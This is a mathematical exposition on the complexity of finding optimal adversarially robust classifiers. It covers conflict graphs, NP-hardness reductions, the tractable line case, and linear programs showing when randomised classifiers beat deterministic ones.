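Shaeiri and colleagues start from a graph with k vertices and turn each vertex into a data point with its own label and probability 1/k. The points have one coordinate for every pair of vertices, k(k − 1)/2 in all, whether or not an edge joins the pair. A point's entry is 0 in every coordinate whose pair does not include its vertex. In the coordinate of a pair that does include it, the entry is λ or −λ. If an edge joins the pair, both points have λ there. If not, one has λ and the other −λ. The size of λ depends on the norm:

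λ = ε / (2k − 4)^(1/p) for finite p, and λ = ε for p = ∞

For a path of four vertices, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, the points are:

| Point | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | −λ | −λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | λ | 0 | 0 | λ | −λ | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | λ | 0 | λ | 0 | λ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | λ | 0 | λ | λ |

To find the distance between two points, look first at the coordinates that pair one of their vertices with some third vertex. There are 2k − 4 of these, and in each of them one point has ±λ and the other has 0, a difference of λ. The only other coordinate that matters is the one for the pair itself, where the difference is 0 if an edge joins the two vertices and 2λ if not. So for finite p:

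distance between adjacent vertices = λ(2k − 4)^(1/p) = ε

distance between other vertices = λ(2k − 4 + 2ᵖ)^(1/p) > ε

For p = ∞, points whose vertices are adjacent are ε apart and the others are 2ε apart. On the path with p = 2, λ is ε/2, and these distances are ε and about 1.41ε. In every norm, two data points are within ε of each other exactly when an edge joins their vertices.

From here, Shaeiri and colleagues argue that a classifier is robustly correct on a point when it gives that point's label to the point and all its neighbours in the graph. Two adjacent vertices then cannot both be robustly correct, and neither can two vertices with a common neighbour, because that neighbour would need both labels. The robustly correct vertices must therefore be at least three edges apart. Shaeiri and colleagues call such a set a distance-3 independent set and conclude that an optimal robust classifier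 would identify a largest one. On the path, vertices 1 and 4 are three edges apart, so the argument gives an accuracy ceiling of 2/4.

Finding a largest distance-3 independent set is NP-hard, by reduction from the ordinary independent set problem. The reduction takes a graph in which every vertex has at least one edge, puts a new vertex in the middle of each edge, and joins all the new vertices to one another. Two old vertices are now two steps apart if an edge joined them and three steps apart if not, while a new vertex is within two steps of every other vertex. The distance-3 independent sets with more than one member are therefore exactly the old graph's independent sets with more than one member.

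### The attacker can leave the data points

The mistake is in considering only the neighbours. By the definition that Shaeiri and colleagues give, the attacker may move a point to any input within ε, but their argument covers only the moves that end at another data point. The inputs in between turn out to matter a great deal. One of them is the origin, where all coordinates are 0. Each data point has k − 1 nonzero entries, so for finite p its distance from the origin is

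λ(k − 1)^(1/p) = ε × ((k − 1)/(2k − 4))^(1/p)

This distance is at most ε whenever k is 3 or more, and exactly ε for p = ∞. The attacker can therefore move every data point to the origin. Any classifier gives the origin only one label, and the data points all have different labels, so it is robustly correct on at most one of them. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore 1/k, which a classifier achieves by giving the same label everywhere. This holds for every graph with three or more vertices, so the optimal robust classifier is trivial to find and contains no information about the graph. On the path, every data point is about 0.87ε from the origin, and the highest robust accuracy is 1/4 instead of 2/4.

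Shaeiri and colleagues give a separate construction for ℓ0 attackers, and it has the same problem. Adjacent points agree in one coordinate, other pairs agree in none, and the attacker may change all but one of a point's d coordinates. An input that copies a different coordinate from each data point is then within reach of all of them.

The argument does work if the attacker may only swap one data point for another. Shaeiri and colleagues also mention a very general attack, in which any relation between inputs can define the allowed moves, and there one can encode the graph directly in the relation. But the theorem is about perturbation balls in an ℓp norm, which require a change to the proof.

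### Doubling λ

The change is small. If λ is twice as large, adjacent points are exactly 2ε apart and all other pairs are farther apart than that, so two perturbation balls overlap exactly when an edge joins the vertices. Every point has its own label, so the conflict graph is the graph from which the construction started. The accuracy ceiling is the size of its largest independent set divided by k, and the reduction now starts from the ordinary independent set problem instead of the distance-3 version. The distances in the two most common norms are:

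| | Original λ | Doubled λ |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2, adjacent | ε | 2ε |
| p = 2, not adjacent | ε√(k/(k − 2)) | 2ε√(k/(k − 2)) |
| p = ∞, adjacent | ε | 2ε |
| p = ∞, not adjacent | 2ε | 4ε |
| Balls that overlap (k ≥ 3) | all pairs | adjacent pairs only |

Doubling λ has the same effect as halving ε, so it is simpler to set λ = 1, which makes every entry 0, 1 or −1, and choose ε to suit. For p = 2, adjacent points are then √(2k − 4) apart and the others √(2k), and any value of 2ε strictly between these distances works. For the path, the distances are 2 and about 2.83, and ε = 1.2 gives a conflict graph identical to the path. For p = ∞, the distances are 1 and 2, and ε = 0.75 works for every graph. With these choices no two balls merely touch, so it does not matter whether touching counts as overlapping.

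The path of four vertices has a ceiling of 2/4 after the repair, which matches the number from the original argument only by coincidence. On a path of five vertices, the largest distance-3 independent set has two members, such as 1 and 4, while the largest independent set has three, namely 1, 3 and 5.

The reduction must also turn the resulting classifier back into an independent set. Checking the classifier on every input in a ball may be infeasible, but checking the data points and the midpoint of each edge is enough. The reduction keeps a vertex if the classifier gives that vertex's label to its data point and to the midpoints of all its edges. The kept vertices form an independent set, because adjacent vertices have different labels and the classifier gives their shared midpoint only one label. They also include every vertex on which the classifier is robustly correct, so if the classifier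 is optimal, they form a largest independent set. Finding them takes only one query for each vertex and each edge.

So the theorem of Shaeiri and colleagues is true, and for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. (For ℓ0 attackers, a similar adjustment to ε works, with one extra coordinate if d is even.)

### Three labels are enough

In this construction the number of classes equals the number of data points, so the result doesn't show that the problem is hard for a dataset with ten classes and thousands of examples of each. Yang and colleagues had already stated in 2019 that the problem is hard with only three classes, but they gave no proof.

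The vertex cover problem that determines the lowest robust error also arises in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025), which studies a different attack. The attacker adds bad examples to the training data to cause an error on a particular input. The goal is to attach a guarantee to each prediction, which holds if the attacker added at most b examples and the true classes are far enough apart. Computing the guarantee requires finding the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves the classes separated by a given distance. This is the same vertex cover problem, and with two labels Blum and Saless also solve it by matching.

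For three labels, the reduction starts from cubic graphs, in which every vertex has exactly three edges. Finding a smallest vertex cover, or equivalently a largest independent set, is still NP-hard on these graphs. The reduction first colours the vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. By Brooks' theorem, this is possible for any connected cubic graph except the complete graph on four vertices, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds the colouring.

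In the main case of the theorem, some vertex v has two neighbours, a and b, that are not joined to each other and whose removal leaves the rest of the graph connected. We give a and b the same colour, then colour the other vertices in order of their distance from v in the remaining graph, farthest first. Every vertex except v still has an uncoloured neighbour when we reach it, so its other two neighbours use at most two colours and a third is free. When we reach v, all three of its neighbours have colours, but a and b share one, so a colour is again free.

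Next, each vertex becomes a point with one coordinate for each edge of the graph. The coordinate is 1 if the edge ends at the vertex and 0 otherwise, so every point has three 1s. Adjacent vertices share one edge, so their points differ in four coordinates and are √4 = 2 apart. Non-adjacent vertices share no edge, so their points differ in six coordinates and are √6 ≈ 2.45 apart. With ε = 1.1, the balls around two points overlap when the points are at most 2.2 apart, which happens exactly when the vertices are adjacent.

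Finally, the label of each point is the colour of its vertex. Points with the same label never conflict, so an edge between two vertices of the same colour would be missing from the conflict graph. The colouring has no such edges, so the conflict graph is exactly the original graph. A graph that needs only two colours would give a two-class problem, which a matching can solve, so the hard cases all come from graphs that need three.

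The same points also work for any ℓp norm with finite p, where the two distances are 4^(1/p) and 6^(1/p), so a suitable ε exists. An ℓ0 attacker who may change two coordinates can bring two points together exactly when they differ in at most four. Since every point is a string of 0s and 1s, the problem remains NP-hard when all inputs are bits and the attacker can flip two of them. The points do not work in the ℓ∞ norm, because any two different bit strings are exactly 1 apart. Yang and colleagues also mention this difficulty for data with binary features. The signs from the earlier construction work instead. Each pair of non-adjacent vertices gets one coordinate, in which one of the two has the entry 1, the other −1, and all remaining vertices 0. Non-adjacent vertices are then 2 apart and adjacent ones at most 1 apart, so ε = 0.75 gives the right conflicts with the same three labels.

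The problem is also NP-hard for distributions with a density. With ε = 1.1, we can spread the probability of each point evenly over a region of radius 0.05 around it. Inputs from the regions of adjacent vertices are at most 2.1 apart, so they still conflict, while inputs from the regions of non-adjacent vertices are at least 2.34 apart, so they do not. A classifier therefore cannot be robustly correct at inputs in both of two adjacent regions, and the upper limit on robust accuracy is unchanged.

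### A triangular prism

The smallest graph to which the three-colour reduction applies in an interesting way is the triangular prism. It has two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, and three more edges, 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6, that connect them. Its nine edges give nine coordinates:

| Point | Label | 12 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 46 | 56 | 14 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
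| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Points 1 and 2 both have a 1 in the first column and differ in four others, so they are 2 apart. Points 1 and 5 have no 1 in common and are 2.45 apart.

The three points of each triangle conflict with one another, so a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one point per triangle, or two in the whole prism. Points 1 and 5 do not conflict, so the best robust accuracy is 2/6, although the Bayes classifier gets all six points right when there is no attacker. Six pairs of points achieve the best robust accuracy. In three of them, both points have the same label (1 and 6 are both A, 2 and 4 are both B, 3 and 5 are both C), so answering A everywhere is optimal.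 The other three pairs give classifiers that use two labels.

The matching method gives the wrong answer here. The edges 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6 form a matching of size three, the largest possible with six points. If the graph were bipartite, its smallest vertex cover would also have three points, and the ceiling would be 3/6. But a vertex cover of the prism needs two points from each triangle, four in all.

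### On a line, any number of labels is easy

The reductions so far use inputs with many coordinates, k(k − 1)/2 for the repaired 2020 construction and 3n/2 for a cubic graph with n vertices. If the inputs are single numbers, the problem becomes easy again for any number of labels.

We sort the points from left to right, with positions x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. A set of points has no conflicts if no two consecutive members conflict. To see why, suppose two non-consecutive members conflict, so they have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. The label must then change between two consecutive members on the way from one to the other. Those two are also at most 2ε apart, so they conflict as well.

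It is therefore enough to check each point against the previous one kept. Let W(i) be the largest total probability of a set without conflicts whose rightmost point is i. Then

W(i) = pᵢ + the largest W(j) over all earlier points j that do not conflict with i

where the second term is 0 if there is no such j. This is correct because removing i from the best set leaves a set without conflicts that ends at some earlier point j, and because adding i to any such set creates no conflict as long as i and j do not clash. The accuracy ceiling is the largest W(i), and recording which j was chosen at each step recovers the set itself. Working out all the values takes about n²/2 comparisons. (One can do better by storing the best value so far for each label and the best value among points more than 2ε to the left. After sorting, each new point then takes a couple of look-ups.)

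Here is an example with six equally likely points, three labels and ε = 0.6, so that points with different labels conflict if they are at most 1.2 apart. The table gives W in units of 1/6:

| Position | Label | Best earlier point | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | none | 1 |
| 0.5 | B | none | 1 |
| 1 | C | none | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 or 0.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | A | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 2 |
| 4 | C | 2 or 2.5 | 3 |

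The best possible robust accuracy is 3/6, reached for example by classifying the points at 0.5, 2 and 4 robustly. The first three points all conflict with one another, so the graph is not bipartite. The largest matching has two edges, and computing the accuracy from it would wrongly give 4/6.

### In the plane, it is hard again

The argument for the line relies on an order in which any conflict shows up between neighbours, and points in the plane have no such order. But not every graph can be drawn in the plane with all joined vertices closer together than all unjoined ones. Blum and Saless use the Petersen graph, a cubic graph with ten vertices, to explain why they need a coordinate for each edge. In its usual drawing, some unjoined vertices are closer together than some joined ones.

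If every point has its own label, no other arrangement of the Petersen graph in the plane works either. The graph cannot be drawn in the plane without crossings, so some two edges u–v and x–y, each at most 2ε long, must cross. By the triangle inequality, the distances from u to x and from v to y add up to at most the combined length of the two edges, which is at most 4ε, so at least one of them is at most 2ε. The same is true of the distances from u to y and from v to x. Whichever distance in each pair is at most 2ε, three of the four points all conflict with one another, but the Petersen graph has no three vertices that are all joined.

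A hardness proof for the plane must therefore start from graphs that one can draw without crossings. Clark, Colbourn and Johnson (1990) took this approach in *Unit Disk Graphs* to prove that finding a smallest vertex cover, and so a largest independent set, is NP-hard for unit disk graphs. A unit disk graph has one vertex for each of a set of equal disks in the plane, and an edge wherever two disks meet, even if they only touch. If each data point has a different label and a disk of radius ε around it, this is exactly the conflict graph for straight-line distance.

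Their reduction takes a graph that can be drawn without crossings and has at most three edges at each vertex. Finding the largest independent set is already NP-hard for such graphs. The reduction draws the graph along the lines of a square grid and replaces each edge with a chain of small disks, each touching only its neighbors in the chain. Each chain has an even number of disks, say 2q, between the disks for the edge's two ends, and it adds exactly q to the size of the largest independent set. If an independent set of the original graph leaves out one end of the edge, one can add every other disk in the chain, starting next to that end, which gives q more. Conversely, the 2q disks form q touching pairs, so no independent set contains more than q of them. If the set contains both ends of the edge, it cannot contain the first or last disk of the chain, and the rest form q − 1 touching pairs,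 so it contains at most q − 1 disks of the chain. Removing one end of each such edge, and then all the chains, therefore leaves an independent set of the original graph and shrinks the set by at most q for each chain.

The construction of Clark and colleagues needs only three labels. The disks for the original vertices get label A, and the disks along each chain alternate between B and C, so no two disks that meet have the same label. Finding an optimal robust classifier is therefore NP-hard even with three classes and two-dimensional inputs, whereas matching solves the two-class case and the problem is also tractable on a line.

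Dvořák and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Target Set Selection in Simple Geometric Networks*, give exact positions for such disks. They take a grid with spacing 1 and disks of diameter 1/7, which corresponds to ε = 1/14, and show how to fit 6, 7, 8 or 9 disks between two neighbouring grid points so that each meets only the ones next to it. Choosing the number lets them give every chain the length the proof requires. They also place a second copy of some disks on top of the first so that every disk meets exactly three others, which shows that the problem is NP-hard even when no point has many conflicts. If every point conflicts with at most two others, however, the conflict graph consists of separate paths and rings, and one can find the best set for each quickly.

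### What the worst case leaves open

Shaeiri and colleagues end their paper by asking which general properties of a distribution make its optimal robust classifier easy to find. Two such properties are having only two labels and having a single coordinate. Problems with more labels and more coordinates can also be easy. For example, if the inputs are points with whole-number coordinates in the plane and 2ε is between 1 and √2, only direct neighbours on the grid can conflict. The grid is bipartite, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, so the optimum can be found by matching even if every point has a different label.

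Another easy case is a conflict graph that consists of many small, disconnected pieces. Points in different pieces do not affect each other, so one can solve each piece separately and add up the results. Suppose 300 points form 50 prisms that are far apart. Trying all 64 subsets of each prism means checking only 3,200 subsets, instead of all 2^300 subsets of the points.

Even the worst case is hard only if P ≠ NP, which is an open question. If P = NP, there would be a fast way to tell whether some classifier reaches a given robust accuracy. One could use it to find the highest achievable robust accuracy, then go through the points one at a time, deleting each point whose removal leaves the largest achievable weight unchanged. The remaining points would be a heaviest independent set, and the nearest-point rule would turn them into an optimal robust classifier.

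## Randomised classifiers and approximate answers

A deterministic classifier is robustly correct on at most two corners of the pentagon, although counting edges left room for two and a half. A randomised classifier can use the remaining half. It gives each input z a probability f(z, y) for every label y and draws its answer from these probabilities. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, so the best attack moves x to the input in B(x) where the true label is least likely. The classifier's chance of being right on the point (x, y) is then

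q(x, y) = the smallest f(z, y) over all z in B(x)

and its robust accuracy is the average of q over random labelled points. For a deterministic classifier, q is 1 on the robustly correct points and 0 on the others, so this agrees with the earlier definition.

On the pentagon, a randomised classifier can choose between the two corners' labels with equal probability wherever two balls overlap, and give the corner's own label in the rest of each ball. Every corner then has q = 1/2, so the robust accuracy is 50%, compared with 40% for the best deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, get the same two numbers for a pentagon with five different labels, because the same pairs of corners conflict.

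### A linear program with one constraint per overlap

The probabilities that a classifier gives to the labels at any input add up to 1. So if the balls of several points with different labels share an input, the q values of those points add up to at most 1. Dai and colleagues call such a group a hyperedge, and the hyperedges together form the conflict hypergraph. A single point also counts as a hyperedge, and an edge of the conflict graph is a hyperedge with two points. With K classes, a hyperedge can have up to K points, one from each class.

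The best robust accuracy of any randomised classifier, which we can call the randomised ceiling, is the solution of a linear program. If p(v) is the probability of point v, the program is:

maximise Σᵥ p(v) q(v)

subject to q(v) ≥ 0 for every point v, and Σ q(v) ≤ 1 over the points v of each hyperedge

Every classifier satisfies these constraints. Conversely, any values q that satisfy them come from some classifier. At an input z, this classifier gives each label a probability equal to the largest q among the points with that label whose balls contain z, and gives any leftover probability to an arbitrary label. The points that supply these values, at most one for each label, all have z in their balls, so they form a hyperedge and their values add up to at most 1. Each point's label then has probability at least q everywhere in the point's ball.

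If we allow only the values 0 and 1, at most one point in each hyperedge can have the value 1, and solving the program means finding the heaviest independent set. This restriction makes the problem NP-hard for three or more classes. Without it, standard algorithms solve the program in time polynomial in its size.

### The attacker's program

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns a weight z(e) ≥ 0 to each hyperedge e and minimises the total weight, while requiring that, for every point v, the hyperedges containing v have a total weight of at least p(v).

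Dai and colleagues turn any such weights into an attack. The attacker picks one shared input for each hyperedge and splits each point's probability among the shared inputs of its hyperedges, sending at most z(e) to the input for hyperedge e. The points sent to that input all have different labels, so any classifier is right on at most z(e) of the probability there. Its total accuracy is therefore at most the sum of the weights.

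On the pentagon, the best weights are 1/10 for each of the five edges. The attacker tosses a coin for each corner and moves it to the midpoint of one of its two sides. Two labels are then equally likely at each midpoint, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. A deterministic classifier also reaches 50% against this attack, but an attacker who knows its answers can reduce its accuracy to 40%. The pentagon has an equilibrium when both sides can randomise, which it lacked when both had to make fixed choices.

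### When three balls meet

Three points are enough to make the randomised ceiling differ from the deterministic one. Suppose three points with different labels lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. For ε from 0.5 up to 1/√3, or about 0.577, every two balls overlap but the three balls have no input in common. Beyond that, all three contain the centre of the triangle. Dai and colleagues solve the program in both cases, with u, v and w for the three points:

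no common input: randomised ceiling = the largest of p(u), p(v), p(w) and 1/2

a common input: randomised ceiling = the largest of p(u), p(v) and p(w)

The paper prints these values as losses, but they are accuracies. In both cases, the highest accuracy a deterministic classifier can reach is the largest of the three probabilities. If the points are equally likely, randomising raises the highest accuracy from 1/3 to 1/2 when there is no common input, but doesn't help when there is one. If one point has a probability of at least 1/2, always giving its label is optimal in both cases.

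The triangular prism from the hardness proof behaves in the same way. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, and the centre of each triangle is 1.155 from its corners. At ε = 1.1, the balls around neighbouring points overlap, but no three balls share a point. The randomised ceiling is 1/2 and the deterministic ceiling is 1/3. At ε = 1.2, the conflict graph is the same, but the three balls in each triangle now share its centre, so the randomised ceiling also falls to 1/3. The conflict graph therefore determines the deterministic ceiling but not the randomised one.

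A larger version of the triangle, also from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, has K equally likely points with K different labels. Point i has a 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. In straight-line distance, the balls around any m points share an input exactly when ε is at least √((m − 1)/m). Once ε reaches 0.71, all pairs conflict and the deterministic ceiling drops from 1 to 1/K. The randomised ceiling is 1/2 while only pairs overlap, 1/3 once triples do (ε ≥ 0.82), and so on until it reaches 1/K, which happens at ε = 0.95 with ten classes.

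The effect also appears when the data are spread out. Dai and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of three round Gaussian clouds in the plane, with centres at distance 3 from the origin. They compared the optimal randomised classifier with the better of two deterministic rules, dividing the plane into three sectors or always giving the same label. The two matched up to ε = 2.5 when the variance was 0.05, and up to 2.3 when it was 0.5. For larger ε the randomised classifier did better, and it used probabilities near one half for most points.

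### Two classes: randomising never helps

With two classes, every hyperedge has one or two points, and some optimal solution of the program uses only the values 0 and 1. Starting from any optimal solution, we take the points whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, raise the values on the + side by a small amount and lower those on the − side by the same amount. The sum on an edge between two such points does not change. An edge from such a point to one with the value 0 has a sum below 1, so it allows a small shift, and an edge to one with the value 1 is impossible because the sum would exceed 1. The objective changes in proportion to the shift, so either this shift or its opposite does not lower it. We continue until some value reaches 0 or 1, then repeat with the remaining points. This produces an independent set at least as heavy as the original solution, so the deterministic and randomised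 ceilings are equal. The argument fails for a ring of five points, which cannot be split into two sides with every edge running between them.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that for any randomised two-class classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let f(z) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers + at z, and let hₜ be the deterministic classifier that answers + wherever f(z) exceeds t. A + point is robustly correct under hₜ when t is below the smallest f in its ball, and a − point is robustly correct when t is at least the largest f in its ball. If we choose t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that a point is robustly correct equals its q under f. The robust accuracy of f is therefore the average robust accuracy of hₜ over all t, so at least one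 hₜ is at least as robust as f.

This result puts no limit on the shape of the deterministic classifier. If we restrict the classifiers, a mixture can be better than any of them. In an example from the same paper, one point of the first class has probability 1/2 and three points of the other class have probability 1/6 each. No straight-line boundary has a robust error below 1/3, and two different boundaries reach it. Choosing between these two with a coin toss gives 1/4. The gain comes from a point with probability 1/6 on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but has no single input that fools both. The paper calls this a matching penny configuration, after the game in which one player wins by guessing the other's coin. Its main formula holds for any mixture:

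robust error of the mixture = average robust error of its members − average matching penny gap

The gap at a point is the share of members that the attacker can fool there by attacking each one separately, minus the largest share it can fool with a single input. In the example, the average gap is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, which equals 1/3 − 1/4. By the threshold argument, one of two deterministic rules must do even better, either "answer + if both members do" or "answer + if at least one does". Every deterministic error in the example is a multiple of 1/6, so the better rule has an error of at most 1/6. Its boundary has a corner, so no straight line can reproduce it.

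Earlier results on randomising seemed to conflict because they concern different games. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a randomised classifier can beat any deterministic one, while Pydi and Jog found that deterministic classifiers are enough for two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that the attacker in the first result is regularised, meaning that its objective includes a penalty as well as the classifier's error. Pinot and colleagues also reported 55% accuracy under attack for a mixture of classifiers on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for ordinary training on attacked images. Such figures depend on the strength of the attack, and strong attacks on a randomised classifier are hard to find.

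The ceiling for randomised classifiers also assumes that the attacker has only one try. On the pentagon, the 50% classifier has a 1/1024 chance of surviving ten independent draws, while a deterministic classifier that protects two corners protects them against any number of tries.

### More classes: when it can help

For three or more classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues identify the patterns of points that leave room for a gap. Fix the positions, the labels and ε. Some choice of probabilities for the points makes the randomised ceiling higher than the deterministic one if and only if at least one of these holds:

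- Some group of points all conflict with one another, but their balls have no common input.
- The conflict graph contains a ring of five or more points, odd in number, with no other edges between them, or the complement of such a ring (the same points, with edges exactly where the ring has none).

The triangle is an example of the first pattern and the pentagon of the second. A graph without the second pattern is called perfect, and the proof uses a theorem about perfect graphs. Every bipartite graph is perfect, so this proves the two-class result again.

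The first pattern cannot occur in the ℓ∞ norm, where the balls are boxes. If every two boxes overlap, their ranges in each coordinate overlap too. Intervals that overlap in pairs always have a point in common, and combining these points over all coordinates gives an input that lies in every box. The pentagon's conflict graph can still arise in ℓ∞, so randomising can help against ℓ∞ attacks, the most common kind in research on images.

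On a line, neither pattern can occur, whatever the number of labels. The first is impossible for intervals. To rule out the second, take three points i, j and k from left to right, where neither i and j nor j and k conflict. If i and k conflicted, they would have different labels and be at most 2ε apart. Then j would be within 2ε of both and would have to share both labels, which is impossible. So i and k do not conflict, and an ordering with this property makes the conflict graph perfect. The dynamic program from the hardness discussion therefore also gives the randomised ceiling.

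The two patterns are necessary for a gap but do not guarantee one for particular probabilities, as the triangle with one very likely corner shows. A fast method can check for the patterns, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that deciding whether the gap for a given distribution reaches a given size is co-NP-complete. Given the randomised ceiling, a fast method for deciding this could also be used to find the heaviest independent set.

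The gap can get close to 1/2 even when no three points all conflict with one another. The construction joins six copies of a graph without creating triangles, and the largest independent set becomes at most four times as big. Applying this five times, starting from the pentagon, gives 38,880 points, of which a deterministic classifier can protect at most 2,048, or 5.3%. Giving every point the value 1/2 satisfies all the constraints, so the randomised ceiling is at least 50%.

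### How large the program gets

If class i has nᵢ points, the number of groups that might be hyperedges is

(1 + n₁)(1 + n₂) … (1 + n_K)

since a group contains either one point or none from each class. For three classes with 1,000 points each, this is about a billion. For the training images of CIFAR-10, with ten classes of 5,000 images, it is about 10³⁷. Most groups are not hyperedges when ε is small, but the number that are can grow very quickly with ε.

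For a fixed number of classes, the number of hyperedges is at most a fixed power of the number of points, so the randomised ceiling can be computed in polynomial time. With three classes, the best randomised classifier is therefore easier to find than the best deterministic one, which is NP-hard to find. This advantage disappears when the number of classes can grow with the data. In the ℓ∞ norm, hyperedges are exactly the groups of points that all conflict with one another, and any graph can be a conflict graph if every point has its own label. The randomised ceiling is then, up to scale, the fractional chromatic number of the complementary graph, which is NP-hard to compute.

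Checking one group is easy. In straight-line distance, several balls of radius ε share an input exactly when a single ball of radius ε contains all their centres. Dai and colleagues compute the radius r of the sphere through the points from their distances alone. If D is the matrix of squared distances and 1 is a column of ones, then

r² = 1 / (2 · 1ᵀD⁻¹1)

For the triangle with sides of length 1, this gives r² = 1/3, so the threshold is 0.577. If the centre of the sphere falls outside the shape the points span, as with an obtuse triangle, a smaller ball contains all the points, and one has to compute its radius from fewer of them.

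Listing the hyperedges and solving the program takes the most time. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 4 in straight-line distance, Dai and colleagues' computation took 188 seconds with only pairs and almost three hours with triples. With groups of four, it had not finished after a day.

### Upper and lower bounds

Leaving out the large hyperedges is one way to shorten the program. With fewer constraints, the optimal value cannot decrease, so it is an upper bound on the randomised ceiling and therefore on the robust accuracy of every classifier. Keeping only hyperedges of at most m points corresponds exactly to a game in which the attacker, after moving the input, must also give the classifier a list of m labels that includes the true one. For m = 1 the list reveals the true label, and for m = K it gives no information. In the triangle with a common input, a list of two labels rules out one point, so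 the classifier can be right half the time instead of a third.

On image data, leaving out the larger groups barely changed the bound at small ε. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, adding the 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four did not change it. In three-class problems, triples began to matter only once the lowest error was above 0.4. Triples probably add little at small ε because few points then have the value 1/2. As in the triangle, a triple can change the bound only if its three values would otherwise sum to more than 1, which in the pairs-only solution typically means that all three are 1/2.

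A cruder upper bound uses only the two-class problems. For each pair of classes, matching gives the lowest robust error on their points. In the corresponding game, the attacker sees the class of a point, but not the point itself, before choosing which two labels to put on the list. If all classes are equally likely, the attacker pairs the classes to make the average error as high as possible, and may divide a class between several partners. The bound misses some conflicts because a class cannot be fully paired with more than one other. On MNIST, for example, 9 is easily confused with both 4 and 7, but the 9s cannot be fully paired with both.

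A lower bound on the deterministic ceiling comes from the Caro–Wei theorem in graph theory. Put the points in random order and keep each one that comes before all the points it conflicts with. No two kept points conflict, and a point with d conflicts survives with probability 1/(d + 1). The average weight of the kept points is the sum of p(v)/(d(v) + 1), and some independent set is at least that heavy. Dai and colleagues generalise this by drawing the points with unequal weights w(v), which gives the bound

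Σᵥ p(v) w(v) / (w(v) + total weight of the points in conflict with v)

They take w from the solution of the pairs-only program, which already favours points that are easy to protect.

For the pentagon and the prism, the values are:

| | Pentagon | Prism, ε = 1.1 | Prism, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from pairs of classes | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Upper bound from hyperedges of two points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
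| Randomised ceiling | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Deterministic ceiling | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| Caro–Wei lower bound | 33% | 25% | 25% |

On both examples, the Caro–Wei bound is worse than always giving the most common label. It is weak when points have many conflicts. On the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, it nearly met the upper bounds at the values of ε common in practice, but the gap widened sharply from about ε = 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Where the bounds nearly meet, they closely estimate the best possible robust accuracy without any search over independent sets, and randomised classifiers have almost no advantage over deterministic ones.

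### Matching solves the pairs-only program

The linear program with only pairwise constraints can be solved with the flow method for two classes instead of a general solver. Each point v gets a copy v′, and each conflict between u and w becomes two edges, one from u to w′ and one from w to u′. Every edge joins an original to a copy, so the graph is bipartite and the flow method finds its heaviest independent set. Each point v then gets the value 1 if the set contains both v and v′, 1/2 if it contains one of them, and 0 if it contains neither.

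These values satisfy the constraints, because the set cannot contain both u and w′, or both w and u′, so the values of u and w add up to at most 1. They are also optimal, because any solution of the original program, placed on both the originals and the copies, gives a solution of the doubled program with twice the weight, and the doubled program always has an optimal solution made of 0s and 1s.

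The values also narrow the search for the best deterministic classifier. By the Nemhauser–Trotter theorem, some heaviest independent set contains every point with value 1 and no point with value 0, so only the points with value 1/2 remain to be decided. All five points of the pentagon have value 1/2, but in a dataset with few conflicts the fraction may be small.

### What can be approximated

The lowest robust error is the weight of the lightest vertex cover of the conflict graph, so a fast method can get within a factor of 2 of it. For n equally likely points, the method goes through the edges of the graph and deletes both endpoints of each edge whose endpoints both remain. The remaining points have no conflicts, so one classifier can be robustly correct on all of them. If the method deletes k pairs, its error is at most 2k/n. The lowest possible error is at least k/n, because the error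 probabilities of any classifier, randomised or not, on the two points in a pair sum to at least 1.

The pairs-only program does better, and it works for any probabilities. Let W₁, W½ and W₀ be the total probabilities of the points with the values 1, 1/2 and 0. The points with the value 1 conflict with no other point whose value is above 0. A deterministic classifier can therefore be robustly correct on all of them and also on the points of the most common label among those with the value 1/2, which have a total probability of at least W½/K. Its robust error is at most W₀ + (1 − 1/K)W½, and no classifier has an error below W₀ + W½/2. Hence

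robust error found ≤ (2 − 2/K) × lowest robust error

The factor is 1 for two classes, 4/3 for three and 1.8 for ten.

The same quantities limit how much randomising can help. The randomised ceiling is at most W₁ + W½/2 and the deterministic one is at least W₁ + W½/K, so they differ by at most 1/2 − 1/K. The difference equals this bound for the K one-hot points and for the prism at ε = 1.1, where it is 1/6.

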